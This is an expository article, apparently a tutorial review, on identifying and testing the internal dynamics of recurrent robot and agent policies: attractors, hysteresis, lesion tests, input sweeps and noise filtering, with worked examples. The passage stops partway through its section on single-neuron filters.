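# Identifying and verifying the internal dynamics of learned robot and agent policies

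## What it means for a policy to have internal dynamics

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a policy is the trained network that turns observations into actions. Some policies compute each action from the current observation alone. Others carry numbers forward from one time step to the next, so what a robot sensed a second ago can still affect what it does now. A policy that carries such numbers is a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities with a rule for how they change over time. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural network families, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) call a network static if it keeps nothing between evaluations, and dynamical if it has an internal state that evolves and influences later outputs. They use "state" to mean the variables that, together with the present input, determine what comes next without the full past.

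For a recurrent policy the rule has two parts:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

a(t) = g(h(t), o(t))

A walking robot gives the symbols a concrete meaning. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, trained policies for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged machine about the size of a large dog. The observation o(t) is a list of 36 numbers: the body's velocities, rotation rates and orientation, the commanded velocities, and the angle and angular velocity of each of 12 joints. The action a(t) is 12 motor torques, three per leg. The hidden state h(t) is the 256 numbers that a recurrent layer of 128 cells passes to itself at each step. The functions f and g are the trained network. Training fixes them, and while the robot walks only h, o and a change. (In this network the torques come from the freshly updated state. The equations cover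 that case too, because the updated state is itself a function of h(t) and o(t).)

A hidden state is useful when one observation does not contain enough information. For example, a sideways shove accelerates the body. Acceleration is not among the 36 signals, but a network that carries information across steps could work it out from successive velocities. Rush and colleagues suspect that their most robust policy does something like this, but say they would need further analysis to confirm it. The equations do not specify what the hidden state, h, must contain. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue that h can track how the value of the robot's situation changes with each state variable, not just compress the past.

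### The vocabulary in one variable

A system with a single number in it supplies most of the terms:

x(t+1) = w x(t) + u

Here x is the state, u is a constant input and w is the weight with which the state feeds back on itself. With w = 0.9 and u = 1, a state that starts at 0 goes to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and gradually approaches 10. A state of exactly 10 stays there, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. A fixed point is a state that the update rule maps to itself under constant input. For this map, it is x* = u/(1 − w) whenever w is not 1.

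If d is the signed distance from the fixed point, substituting into the map gives d(t+1) = w d(t), so after t steps the distance is wᵗ times its initial value. If w lies between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the fixed point is an attractor, a state to which nearby states converge. If w is larger than 1 or smaller than −1, the fixed point still exists but the state moves away from it. If w is negative, the state switches sides of the fixed point at every step.

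The Jacobian is the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one. In this map it is w. For the walking robot it is a 256-by-256 matrix of derivatives, and each step multiplies a small deviation along one of its eigenvectors by the corresponding eigenvalue. The deviation shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, and complex eigenvalues add rotation. A fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others is called a saddle.

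The time constant is the number of steps in which a deviation falls to about 37 per cent (1/e) of its size. Solving |w|ⁿ = 1/e gives n = −1/ln|w|, which rises steeply as |w| approaches 1, from 1.4 steps for w = 0.5 to 9.5 for w = 0.9 and 99.5 for w = 0.99. Rush and colleagues' robot takes a step every 20 milliseconds, so a deviation would take about a fifth of a second to decay this far with an eigenvalue of 0.9, and about two seconds with one of 0.99.

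At w = 1, the state accumulates its inputs without decay. With no input, every value is a fixed point, and with any constant nonzero input, the state drifts without limit. A qualitative change in long-run behaviour as a parameter crosses some value is called a bifurcation. The linear map has bifurcations at w = 1 and w = −1.

Two things remain out of reach for a linear map, and they are two of the most interesting ones. It cannot have two separate attractors, and it cannot have a rhythm of its own to which it returns after a disturbance. (At w = −1 it does alternate between two values, but every starting point has its own pair, and a nudge moves the state to a new pair for good.) Both become possible once the feedback passes through a curve that flattens out, as it does in most neural networks. Pasemann (2017), in *Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop*, analyses the simplest case, a single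 neuron connected to itself. In the letters used above it is

x(t+1) = w tanh(x(t)) + u

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For w between −1 and 1 there is still one attracting fixed point. At w = 2 and u = 0, the fixed point at zero has a Jacobian of 2 and repels, and the state ends up at either +1.92 or −1.92, where the Jacobian is about 0.17. This is bistability, two attractors under the same constant input. A brief pulse can push the state from one to the other, and it stays there after the pulse has gone, which makes the neuron a one-bit memory.

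A bistable neuron shows hysteresis. If u rises slowly from a low value, the state stays on the lower branch until u reaches about +0.53, where the lower attractor disappears and the state jumps up. If u then falls, the state doesn't jump back until about −0.53. Between these values, the output depends on whether u came from above or below. This difference persists however slowly u changes, whereas the lag of a sluggish linear map disappears as the sweep slows.

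At w = −2 and u = 0, the same neuron alternates between +1.92 and −1.92, and nearby starting points converge to that alternation. An isolated periodic orbit is called a limit cycle, and this is one of the simplest attracting ones.

All of these definitions hold the input constant, but a walking robot's input is never constant. Neuroscientists can often avoid this problem by controlling when the input changes. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, inputs change only between the periods of a task, and each period counts as a separate system with its own fixed points. For robots, Pasemann first treats the sensor signal as a slowly changing parameter, so that the state has time to reach whatever attractor exists for the current signal. When the sensor signal changes nearly as fast as the state, the attractors move before the state reaches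 them. A fixed point is then a reference point that the state may never visit. In the most robust policy of Rush and colleagues, for example, the three fixed points sit in the middle of the loop that the state traces during walking.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Writing about learned policies often conflates three claims, each of which can be true when the next is false: that the policy behaves in a certain way, that its state has a certain structure, and that the structure produces the behaviour.

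A claim about behaviour needs enough trials to cover the conditions in question. Rush and colleagues compared a network that had no recurrent layer with two recurrent policies, whose training passed error signals back through 4 and 16 time steps. They pushed the simulated robots sideways in 20,400 trials, with forces of up to four times body weight. Once its training included small random pushes, the 16-step policy recovered reliably from forces of about three times the robot's weight. Those trials support a claim about whether that simulated robot recovers from sideways pushes, but not about how it recovers.

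Evidence for a claim about structure comes from the weights or from recorded states. It includes the location of fixed points, the eigenvalues there, and what happens to small deviations. Comparison with an untrained network helps, since the architecture alone produces some structure. The 16-step policy had three fixed points, two attractors with a saddle between them. The more fragile 4-step policy had seven, including four saddles.

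It is harder to show that a policy's internal structure causes its behaviour. With a command to stand still and all sensor input at zero, the fragile policy stepped in place while the robust one balanced without stepping. Rush and colleagues attribute the stepping to the fragile policy's more complicated arrangement of fixed points. They may well be right, but their evidence is a comparison between two networks that were trained differently and presumably differ in many other ways. A causal claim needs an intervention that changes the structure, leaves as much else alone as possible, and tests whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Rush and colleagues did make one cruder intervention, setting the recurrent state to zero during walking. The fragile robots kept walking, which is decent evidence that they relied mostly on their current sensor readings.

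Neurons in a policy can have structured activity that doesn't affect behavior. Pasemann describes an eight-neuron network that steers a small robot away from walls. Two of its neurons settle into a rhythm of period 2 after a complete right turn and of period 4 after a complete left turn. Anyone who recorded those neurons could tell which way the robot had turned, yet their activity has no influence on the motors.

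Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, test all three claims. They trained recurrent policies on mazes and simple video games, and let each policy keep its hidden state when an episode ended and the agent went back to the start. After a few episodes, the agents repeated a stable route (behaviour). The hidden state then traced a closed loop, and small deviations from it shrank in trained networks but grew in random ones (structure). To test for cause, they found the directions in the hidden state that correlated best with the shape of the route, set those directions to values from an optimal loop, and scrambled all the others. The agents then typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. Scrambling only the well-correlated directions removed the gain.

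This is good evidence that the loop's position encodes the route, but weaker evidence that the looping itself matters, because the test never stops the cycle while leaving its position intact. Every task also restarted repeatedly, which fed an external rhythm into the network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without restarts may produce fixed points or something else.

### Where the memory can sit

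If a robot keeps turning left after the cue has gone, something is storing the decision, but not necessarily the network.

The hidden state h is the obvious place for a policy to store a value. It can hold the value indefinitely if the value sits at an attractor, or for a while if some eigenvalue is close to 1. Overwriting h mid-turn directly tests whether the policy stores the value there.

A second possibility is frame stacking, in which the programmer stores a window of the last several observations and passes them all to a network that has no state of its own. Rush and colleagues note that many high-performing robot policies use it because recurrent networks are harder to train. With a window of ten steps, an observation drops out at the eleventh step, so any effect that lasts longer must have another source.

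The hand-written code around a policy can also have dynamics, which are easy to overlook. Engineers smooth sensor readings, limit how fast a torque may change, or supply a clock signal so that the network can keep time. A common smoothing filter, y(t+1) = w y(t) + (1 − w) o(t), is the one-variable map again with a varying input, so it also has a time constant. Someone who watches only the robot's movements cannot tell this filter from a network that learned to smooth its inputs. Telling them apart requires recording the signal on both sides of the filter or bypassing it.

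The last place is the body and the environment. Once a robot begins to turn left, away from a wall, its sensor readings change, and even a network with no memory may keep turning in response. Momentum and posture also carry information forward. Unpowered walking machines can walk down a gentle slope with no controller because the swing of their legs produces the rhythm. In the experiments of Rush and colleagues, the network without a recurrent layer also walked, and when the policies were trained without random pushes, it withstood shoves better than either recurrent policy. So a loop in the hidden state during walking does not show that the network generates the gait. The periodic motion of the legs, measured by the joint sensors, can drive the state around a loop by itself.

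An analyst can combine all four into one list of variables and treat them as a single system, which is how joint analysis of a policy and its environment begins. The distinction still matters in practice because replacing the filter erases a memory held there, while picking the robot up and turning it round erases a memory held in its heading.

### Why check, and who has done it

A policy that works is still worth examining internally, because it may pass its tests through a mechanism that fails under conditions nobody tested. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003), for example, describes a small simulated agent that a genetic algorithm produced to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 starting positions used to select it and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random positions, with two stretches of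 poor performance on circles in the gaps between the 24. It also catches diamonds that fall exactly over its centre, because its network is symmetric between left and right and so doesn't move it to either side. A person who knows the mechanism can predict that failure without running a trial. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) points out that, for large robot policies, even after a failure has occurred, watching the robot shows what went wrong but not why.

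Two lines of research supply most of the methods. The first studied evolved robot networks in the 1990s and 2000s. *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) modelled agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems that jointly produce behaviour, and *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop* (Pasemann, Hülse and colleagues, 2007) evolved minimal networks because they are small enough to analyse thoroughly. The second comes from neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks on laboratory tasks and then study how the networks perform them. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) noted that training specifies the function a network performs but not how it performs it, and used a numerical search for fixed points to find out. In a network of 1,000 units trained to store three bits, the search found an attractor for each of the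 eight possible memories and saddles that governed the switches between them. The neuroscience networks had hundreds of units or more and mostly controlled no body, whereas the evolved agents had a body and an environment but only a handful of neurons. The small networks are easier to start with because a two-neuron controller for a Khepera, a wheeled robot a few centimetres across, can be analysed by hand.

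## Testing for hysteresis and tracing it to connections

*Dynamical neural Schmitt trigger for robot control* (Hülse and Pasemann, 2002) analyses an evolved Khepera controller with two inputs and two output neurons. A Schmitt trigger is an electronic switch that turns on at one threshold and off at a lower one. *Evolved Neurodynamics for Robot Control* (Pasemann, Hülse and Zahedi, 2003) describes this type of controller, gives the weights of an evolved example and adds a simpler version with hand-chosen weights.

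The robot's task was to explore a walled area without hitting anything. One input is the average of the three front-left proximity sensors and the other is the average of the three on the front right. Each input rises from about −1, with nothing near, towards +1 as an obstacle gets closer. The two output neurons drive the left and right wheels, forwards when positive and backwards when negative. The evolutionary algorithm scored each candidate with

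F = Σ [κ₁ (O₃ + O₄) + κ₂ |O₃ − O₄|]

where O₃ and O₄ are the outputs to the left and right wheels and the sum runs over time steps. The score rewards forward motion and penalises curving, so κ₁ is positive and κ₂ has to be negative. A collision ended the run. The score has no term for memory, and none for getting out of corners.

All the very successful networks had the same pattern of connections. In the published example, the output neurons excite themselves with weights of 3.19 and 1.46 and inhibit each other with weights of −7.42 and −2.94. Two of the four input weights are large and negative (−11.46 and −4.03), and the other two are small (−0.89 and 0.13). In open space the inputs are near −1, so the negative weights push both wheels forwards. Physical Khepera robots with this network behaved much like the simulated ones and could get out of sharp corners and dead ends.

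### When a single neuron is bistable

Take one output neuron by itself:

x(t+1) = θ + w tanh x(t)

This is the self-connected neuron of the previous section, with θ now representing its total input from elsewhere. At a fixed point, θ = x − w tanh x. For w between 0 and 1, the right-hand side rises with x, so each θ has exactly one fixed point. For w above 1, the right-hand side rises, falls and rises again, so each θ within a certain range has three fixed points, two attractors with a repelling one between them.

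The range ends where the curve turns, which is where its slope, 1 − w(1 − tanh²x), equals zero. That happens at tanh x = ±α, with

α = √(1 − 1/w)

The corresponding x is ±½ ln((1+α)/(1−α)). Putting these two values back into the expression for θ gives two thresholds, equally far from zero, and the distance between them is the width of the hysteresis:

width = |ln((1+α)/(1−α)) − 2wα|

For w = 1.46, α is about 0.56 and the width is about 0.37. For w = 3.19, α is about 0.83 and the width is about 2.92. A weight a little over twice as large therefore gives a range nearly eight times as wide. The range is only 0.04 wide for w = 1.1, just above the critical value, and modest sensor noise would hide it.

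### What the mutual inhibition adds

Those widths hold for neurons cut off from each other. In the complete network, θ includes input from the other neuron, whose output is usually close to +1 or −1. This input adds or subtracts about 2.94 or 7.42, depending on which neuron receives it, and so shifts the bistable range by more than its width. The widths for isolated neurons therefore don't give the sensor readings at which the robot switches.

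The connections between the neurons also form a positive feedback loop, because each neuron inhibits the other. If the left neuron's activity rises, it lowers the right neuron's activity. The right neuron then inhibits the left one less, so the left one's activity rises further.

The hand-built version shows how strong this effect is, because it is symmetric. Its self-connections are 2, its mutual connections −3.5 and its input weights −7. Suppose the sensors push the wheels in opposite directions, with θ on one neuron and −θ on the other. The two states are then mirror images, and the inhibition from one neuron has the same effect as extra self-excitation of the other:

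x(t+1) = θ + (2 + 3.5) tanh x(t)

Using 5.5 in the width formula gives 6.96, compared with 1.07 for a self-weight of 2 alone. Dividing by the input weight of 7 converts these widths to about 0.99 and 0.15 on the sensor scale, which runs from −1 to +1. The evolved network also tends to behave this way. With zero input, a small imbalance between its neurons grows about 7.1-fold per step, more than either self-connection could produce alone.

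Pasemann and colleagues relate the narrow hysteresis ranges, which come from the self-connections, to the angle through which the robot turns at an ordinary obstacle. They consider the wide range, which comes from the mutual loop, necessary for leaving sharp corners. In a corner, a robot that reacts only to its current sensor readings can keep turning back and forth between the left and right walls indefinitely. Wide hysteresis keeps it turning in the direction it started.

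### Deleting the connections

Hülse and Pasemann found this controller by combining evolution with lesion experiments, in which the experimenter removes part of a network and observes what the robot can no longer do. For the hand-built weights, the equations also give the effect of each deletion, and the table lists these calculated values. The hysteresis width is in units of θ, for inputs that push the wheels in opposite directions. The last column describes a head-on approach, when both sensor readings rise together from −1.

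| Connections removed | Width, opposed inputs | Head-on approach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.96 | Both wheels run forwards until the readings reach −0.41; then one reverses, and the turn continues until they fall to −0.58 |
| One self-connection | 4.96 | The wheel that lost its self-connection always reverses, from about −0.5 |
| Both self-connections | 3.44 | From about −0.60 the robot may turn, or both wheels may flip between forwards and backwards at every step |
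| The mutual loop | 1.07 | Both wheels reverse together at +0.08 and run forwards again at −0.08 |

Without the mutual loop, the robot gets stuck in the corner, backing straight out until the sensor readings fall and then driving straight in again. Sensor noise would turn a real robot slightly each time, so it might escape by chance. This failure without the loop agrees with the role Pasemann and colleagues give it.

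Removing one neuron's self-connection makes the robot turn the same way at every head-on obstacle. Without the left neuron's self-connection, the left wheel reverses and the robot turns left, while removing the right neuron's makes it turn right. In the intact symmetric network, a small difference between the sensor readings determines the direction.

The result in the row for both self-connections is unexpected given the neurons' separate widths. With both self-connections removed, neither neuron is bistable alone, yet about half of the wide hysteresis remains because the mutual loop is enough to produce it. The robot does lose protection against a different fault, in which both neurons alternate between positive and negative together. When both are positive, they inhibit each other and go negative. The inhibition then turns into excitation, and both go positive again. With the self-connections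 in place and the inputs at zero, this alternation is unstable and the network switches from it to a turn.

A deletion test on a robot shows that the behaviour depends on the connection, at least in that network, but not that hysteresis is the reason. A self-connection of 2 also adds as much as 2 units of drive to its neuron, and losing that drive is enough to explain the one-sided turning. A neuron with a self-weight of 0.9 would lose to one with a self-weight of 2 in the same way, although 0.9 is too low to make it bistable. The test also doesn't show whether another controller could escape corners without hysteresis.

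Adjusting the mutual weights would be more convincing than deleting the connections. If hysteresis ends the turn, lowering these weights from 3.5 to 3 should change the sensor reading at which the turn ends by an amount that can be calculated from the equations in advance. It also helps to sweep the inputs after each change to measure the hysteresis again, instead of only watching the robot.

### Sweeping an input

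In a policy with hundreds of neurons, nobody can work out the thresholds on paper, but an analyst can measure them from the policy's inputs and outputs. The analyst disconnects the policy from the robot, so that its actions no longer affect its observations, and fixes every observation but one at values recorded during normal operation. The analyst then slowly raises the remaining observation through its normal range and lowers it again. If the output on the way down differs from the output on the way up, the plot of output against input forms a loop.

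A loop at a single input frequency is weak evidence of hysteresis. *The Impact of Multistability on Hysteresis Arising in Linear and Nonlinear Systems* (Rabbah and Chow, 2020) uses a stricter test, in which the loop must keep a finite size as the frequency of a periodic input approaches zero. *Hysteresis in the Linearized Landau-Lifshitz Equation* (Chow and Morris, 2015) presents this definition alongside one based on the internal state, which requires several stable equilibria and dynamics much faster than the input, and describes the two as complementary. For a policy, a frequency sweep provides the external evidence, and a search for attractors provides the internal evidence.

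The smoothing filter of the previous section, with w = 0.9, shows how much the speed matters:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 0.1 u(t)

If u rises by r at every step, x eventually rises at the same rate but stays a fixed distance L below u. Substituting x(t) = u(t) − L into the equation gives r − L = −0.9L, so L = 10r. When u falls at the same rate, x stays 10r above it, so the gap between the two paths is 20r, which is 0.2 at a ramp rate of 0.01 per step and 0.02 at 0.001. Rabbah and Chow prove that no first-order linear equation with a constant, nonzero feedback coefficient can have hysteresis, because it has only one equilibrium for each constant input.

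With w = 2, the gap of a bistable neuron instead narrows towards a limit of 1.07 as the sweep slows. The state takes time to leave the old branch after its attractor vanishes, so a fast sweep overshoots the threshold and makes the loop wider than its limiting size. *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, a mathematical treatment of noisy bistable systems, gives the area of the loop without noise as a static part plus a part that grows as the sweep rate to the power 2/3. A tenfold slower sweep therefore cuts the excess area by a factor of about 4.6, while it cuts a filter's entire loop by a factor of 10.

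If a state accumulates its input, the loop keeps growing as the sweep slows. In Rabbah and Chow's example, dx/dt = sin ωt, x swings through a distance of 2/ω. They don't count this as hysteresis because the loop has no finite limit. Their condition also seems to exclude an example that Chow and Morris had accepted five years earlier, whose output swings through roughly 2/(15ω) and so also grows without limit. Under either definition, loops that grow as the sweep slows suggest that a policy is accumulating its input, so the analyst should look for an eigenvalue near 1 before looking for two attractors.

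Hysteresis does not strictly require two attractors or a nonlinear network. In another of Rabbah and Chow's examples, dx/dt = |du/dt| u, the state moves only while the input is changing. The state can therefore rest at any value when the input is constant, and the hysteresis loop does not shrink to zero as the input sweep slows. A policy that receives a sensor's rate of change as an observation could conceivably behave similarly.

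Restarting the policy from different hidden states is quicker than a very slow sweep, and often more decisive. The analyst holds the input constant at a value inside the loop and runs the policy from two saved hidden states, one from the upward sweep and one from the downward sweep. In the filter above, the difference between the two runs shrinks to under one per cent in 44 steps. In the bistable neuron with w = 2 and θ = 0, the two runs settle 3.83 apart. Trying more starting points may reveal more attractors, but it can't rule out others. A proof of contraction can rule them out, as a later section explains.

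Partial sweeps also help distinguish hysteresis from a filter's fading memory. *Realization of Arbitrary Hysteresis by a Low-dimensional Gradient Flow* (2015) describes the memory in hysteresis as persistent and notes that, in the idealised, rate-independent case, only certain past maxima and minima of the input can matter. The neuron with w = 2 approximates this case in slow sweeps. If it starts on its lower branch, an input that rises to 0.50 and returns to zero has no lasting effect, however long it stayed up. An input that rises to 0.55 and stays there long enough for the jump leaves the neuron on the upper branch, even after the input returns to zero. The filter's response, by contrast, depends on how long the input stayed high and how long ago that was.

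### Noise changes the result

All this assumes a noise-free sweep. Noise can push a bistable system to its other attractor before the input reaches the threshold. In simulations with added noise, *Dynamic hysteresis at a noisy saddle-node shows power-law scaling but nonuniversal exponent* (2023) found that the excess still followed a power of the sweep rate over three orders of magnitude, but that the exponent fell as the noise grew. It also predicts that the loop will shrink with stronger noise. For materials with thermal fluctuations, *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis* (2026) reports an exponent of 1/3 for slow sweeps and 2/3 for fast ones. The crossover rate between these two regimes rises with temperature.

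These results come from physics, and nobody should expect a robot policy to reproduce the exponents, but they do affect how to interpret a sweep. At an exponent of 1/3, a tenfold slower sweep cuts the excess width only by a factor of about 2.2, so two sweep rates could easily give a wrong estimate of the limiting width. Fitting the limiting width, the size of the excess and the exponent requires at least three rates, preferably more.

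A very slow sweep can also miss real bistability when noise is present. If the state hops between attractors many times while the input crosses the bistable range, the average output on the way up matches the average on the way down. The simplest remedy is to switch off sensor noise and random action selection for the main test, then restore them to check whether the memory lasts as long as the task requires. A width of 0.37 may be no use to a robot whose sensor noise moves θ by 0.5.

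### Claims of hysteresis that don't pass

*Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (Subaharan, 2026) trained policies to make their action probabilities follow a target signal described as hysteretic. The target follows the observation with an update rate of 0.15 when the observation is above it and 0.4 when the observation is below it, plus a velocity term. In an environment where a noisy signal eventually drifts upwards, this training reduced how often the policy crossed its decision boundary from 5.35 to 1.63 times per episode. In a plot over time, such a policy could easily appear to resist reversing its decision.

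But the policy is a small feedforward network that receives only the current observation, so a sweep would trace a single curve at every speed. Training changed the shape of that curve. The target is a lag with different speeds in the two directions. It isn't hysteretic in the sense used here either, because under a constant observation it can settle only at the value of that observation.

Different speeds are also a problem in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026), where the policy does have memory. Pae's agent moves through a grid of three zones that differ in how noisy its observations are, and it has a slowly changing internal state of 12 numbers. Every 40 steps, the quietest and noisiest zones swap. The slow state drifted one way after a change from regime A to regime B and the other way after the reverse change, and the two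 drifts had different time courses. Pae calls this directional hysteresis and proposes it as a measurable sign of a perspective-like subjectivity.

The opposite directions are almost inevitable because Pae measured the state along the line joining its average values in the two regimes. Any state that tracks the regime at all will move up that line after one switch and down it after the other. The difference in time course is more interesting, but a system with a single attractor in each regime can produce it by adapting faster in one direction. One could distinguish this from hysteresis by changing the noise levels gradually, at several rates, and by stopping at an intermediate level to see whether the state settles in the same place from both sides. Pae repeated the test with switching periods of 20 and 80 steps, but the changes were still sudden. Pae leaves direct manipulation of the slow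 state to future work.

### Attractors that the policy never reaches

A policy can pass the sweep test and still never use its hysteresis. For example, if the neuron with w = 2 starts on its lower branch and its sensors never raise θ above 0.4, the upper attractor exists but the neuron can't reach it, because it switches only when θ reaches 0.53. Sweeping θ from −1 to +1 would still produce a loop, but that loop plays no part in the robot's behaviour. Sweeps should therefore stay within the recorded range of inputs, and the starting states should come from real runs.

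Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, turned this into a measurement. They call an attractor reachable, for a given starting state and input sequence, if the sequence leaves the hidden state somewhere from which it converges to that attractor. To count reachable attractors, they

1. run the network on a batch of real input sequences and save one hidden state from a random moment in each;
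2. draw one random input and hold it constant;
3. run the network from every saved state for a fixed number of steps, typically 2,000;
4. treat two final states as the same attractor if they lie within 0.0001 of each other.

The score is the number of distinct attractors divided by the number of saved states. A score of 1 means every saved state led to a different attractor.

In one test by Lambrechts and colleagues, an agent in a T-shaped maze sees a cue at the start that tells it which way to turn at the end, then walks down a corridor of up to 200 steps with no further hint. As agents with gated recurrent networks learned the task, their rewards and their scores rose together. The researchers went beyond this correlation by adjusting networks before training so that they had more reachable attractors. In the longest maze, the adjusted networks learned the best policy before any of the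 ordinarily initialised ones, except one variant whose initialisation was already designed for long memory.

The adjustment didn't help the networks classify handwritten digits from a scrambled sequence of pixels, and it made two types of network worse. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that such tasks rely more on transient dynamics, meaning how the state moves on its way to an attractor. So good performance on a task that requires memory doesn't imply that the policy stores anything in attractors.

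The score is imperfect evidence about a particular robot. The constant input is random, so the robot might never encounter it. Slow forgetting can also be mistaken for permanent memory. A difference of size 1 takes about 9.2 time constants to shrink below 0.0001, so after 2,000 steps, two states still count as separate if the difference between them decays with a time constant above roughly 217 steps. For the T-maze, Lambrechts and colleagues waited 10,000 steps, which raises the limit to about 1,090 steps. And if the network settles into a limit cycle, two states at different points of the same cycle count as two attractors. Repeating the count with a longer wait reveals slow forgetting, and plotting a few final trajectories reveals cycles.

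### When the input itself switches the attractor

*A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (Vedovati, Monosov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks hysteretic and is a harder case. Astrocytes are non-neuronal brain cells that act more slowly than neurons. In the model, a slow network representing astrocytes selects one of four rules, and its choice changes the connection weights of a fast network that carries out a short memory task. The correct rule changes without warning after 3 to 25 trials. The slow network's only information about the change is its own last choice and whether a reward followed. A correct choice earns a reward 90 per cent of the time in the easiest version and 48 per cent in the hardest.

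Trained networks kept their choice after one missing reward and switched only after several in a row. The less reliable the rewards in training, the longer they took to switch. To find out why, Vedovati and colleagues held the choice and the reward fixed and let the slow network run. In the example they illustrate, each combination of choice and reward had its own attractor, a limit cycle. While the reward continued, the attractor lay in the region of states that produces the current choice. When the reward stopped, that attractor vanished and another appeared in the region that produces a different choice. The state then moved towards the new attractor, taking three trials in this example to cross the boundary between the regions. In networks trained with less reliable rewards, the state moved more slowly at first, which explains why they took longer to switch.

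They did not test for hysteresis. They report no experiment in which the reward signal falls gradually and rises again. The delay before a switch is compatible with lag, since a state that takes three trials to reach its destination will arrive late even if it has only one destination. They describe a single destination when the choice and the reward are both fixed.

The answer may depend on what the analyst counts as part of the system. The choice is an input to the slow network, but it is also that network's output from the previous trial. If the analyst connects the output back to the input and fixes only the reward, then by Vedovati and colleagues' account, any of the four choices should sustain itself for as long as rewards continue. The network would then have four attractors under the same external input, and past trials would determine which one it occupies. The analyst could check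 this by starting the reconnected network in each of the four regions, rewarding every choice, and seeing whether it ever leaves. Sweeping the reward is harder because the network received only rewards of 0 or 1 after an initial training phase. Intermediate values would differ from those inputs, so the analyst would have to vary the probability of a reward and average over many runs.

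## Testing for noise filtering and locating the filter

Sensor readings jitter even when nothing around the robot changes, and a policy that passes the jitter on makes the robot's motors jitter too. A policy filters noise when it weakens rapid, uninformative fluctuations in its input while letting slower signals pass. This doesn't require two attractors, or even a nonlinear network.

A filter is defined by its effect on each frequency. When a stable linear system receives a sine wave, its output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency. The gain is the output's amplitude divided by the input's, and the phase lag is how far the output trails the input, in degrees of a cycle. A low-pass filter, the usual kind for removing noise, has a higher gain at low frequencies than at high ones.

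### The cost of smoothing

The smoothing filter of the previous section is

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 0.1 u(t)

Suppose it runs at 50 steps a second. Substituting a sine wave for u gives

gain = 0.1 / √(1.81 − 1.8 cos ω)

where ω = 2πf/50 for a frequency of f hertz.

| Frequency | Gain | Phase lag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 0.99 | 7° | 0.20 s |
| 0.84 Hz | 0.71 | 48° | 0.16 s |
| 5 Hz | 0.17 | 99° | 0.05 s |
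| 25 Hz | 0.05 | 180° | 0.02 s |

The gain is 1/√2 at 0.84 Hz. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so 0.84 Hz is the half-power frequency. Engineers often use it as the filter's cut-off, although the gain falls gradually on both sides of it.

White noise has an independent error at each step and contains all frequencies equally. If its variance is σ², the variance V of the filtered noise, once it settles, satisfies V = 0.81V + 0.01σ². This gives V = 0.053σ², so the filter removes about 95 per cent of the noise variance.

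Reducing the noise this way delays the output. At this rate, the time constant of 9.5 steps is 0.19 seconds, and after a sudden change in the input the output takes 0.44 seconds (22 steps) to complete 90 per cent of the change. For a general weight w, the output lags a steadily rising input by D = 1/(1 − w) steps, here 10 steps, and the filter leaves 1/(2D − 1) of the noise variance. Raising w to 0.99 would leave only 0.5 per cent of the noise variance but increase the lag to two seconds, far too long for a robot that must recover from a push.

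Frame stacking can filter noise equally well without a hidden state. The average of the last 19 readings has the same noise variance as the recurrent filter and the same delay on a steady rise, but a different frequency response. The average completely blocks a 2.63 Hz wave, because 19 steps are exactly one cycle, while the recurrent filter passes 30 per cent of it.

### Measuring a policy's frequency response

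As with a hysteresis sweep, the analyst disconnects the policy from the robot and then does the following:

1. Hold every observation at a value recorded during normal operation until the output settles. This is the operating point.
2. Add a small step to one observation, first upwards and then downwards, and time how long the output takes to settle.
3. Replace the step with a sine wave, wait several time constants, and measure the gain and phase lag. Repeat this at frequencies up to half the policy's step rate, the highest that a sampled signal can represent.
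4. Repeat the steps and sine waves at half and twice the amplitude.

A Bode plot shows gain and phase against frequency. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output at every frequency, so the Bode plot stays the same. If the gain changes with amplitude, or the output contains frequencies that are not in the input, the policy is behaving nonlinearly. The analyst can then reduce the amplitude until the gain stops changing.

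Even then, the result holds only near one operating point. Small deviations follow the Jacobian, and in a nonlinear policy the Jacobian depends on the state. Passing the filter's feedback through a tanh gives an example:

x(t+1) = 0.9 tanh x(t) + 0.1 u(t)

Around u = 0, this neuron behaves almost exactly like the linear filter. Around u = 3.1, its state settles near 1, where tanh is flatter. The Jacobian there is 0.38 and the time constant is about one step. Relative to slow signals, 45 per cent of the noise variance gets through, compared with 5.3 per cent around u = 0. A policy built from such neurons could smooth proximity readings well in open space and hardly at all near a wall, so the analyst should repeat the test at several operating points.

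### Single neurons as filters on a walking robot

A bistable neuron can also act as a low-pass filter. In *Designing Simple Nonlinear Filters Using Hysteresis of Single Recurrent Neurons*, Manoonpong, Pasemann and colleagues chose the weights by hand so that a six-legged robot could respond to sounds. The filter is a single self-connected tanh neuron with an input weight of 1 and a bias of −0.1, running at 44,100 steps a second. They fed it sine waves of amplitude 1, from 100 to 1,000 Hz, and varied only the self-connection weight. At a weight of 2.42, the neuron suppressed frequencies above 500 Hz. Increasing the weight from 2.34 to about 2.48 lowered the cut-off from around 1,000 Hz to 100 Hz.

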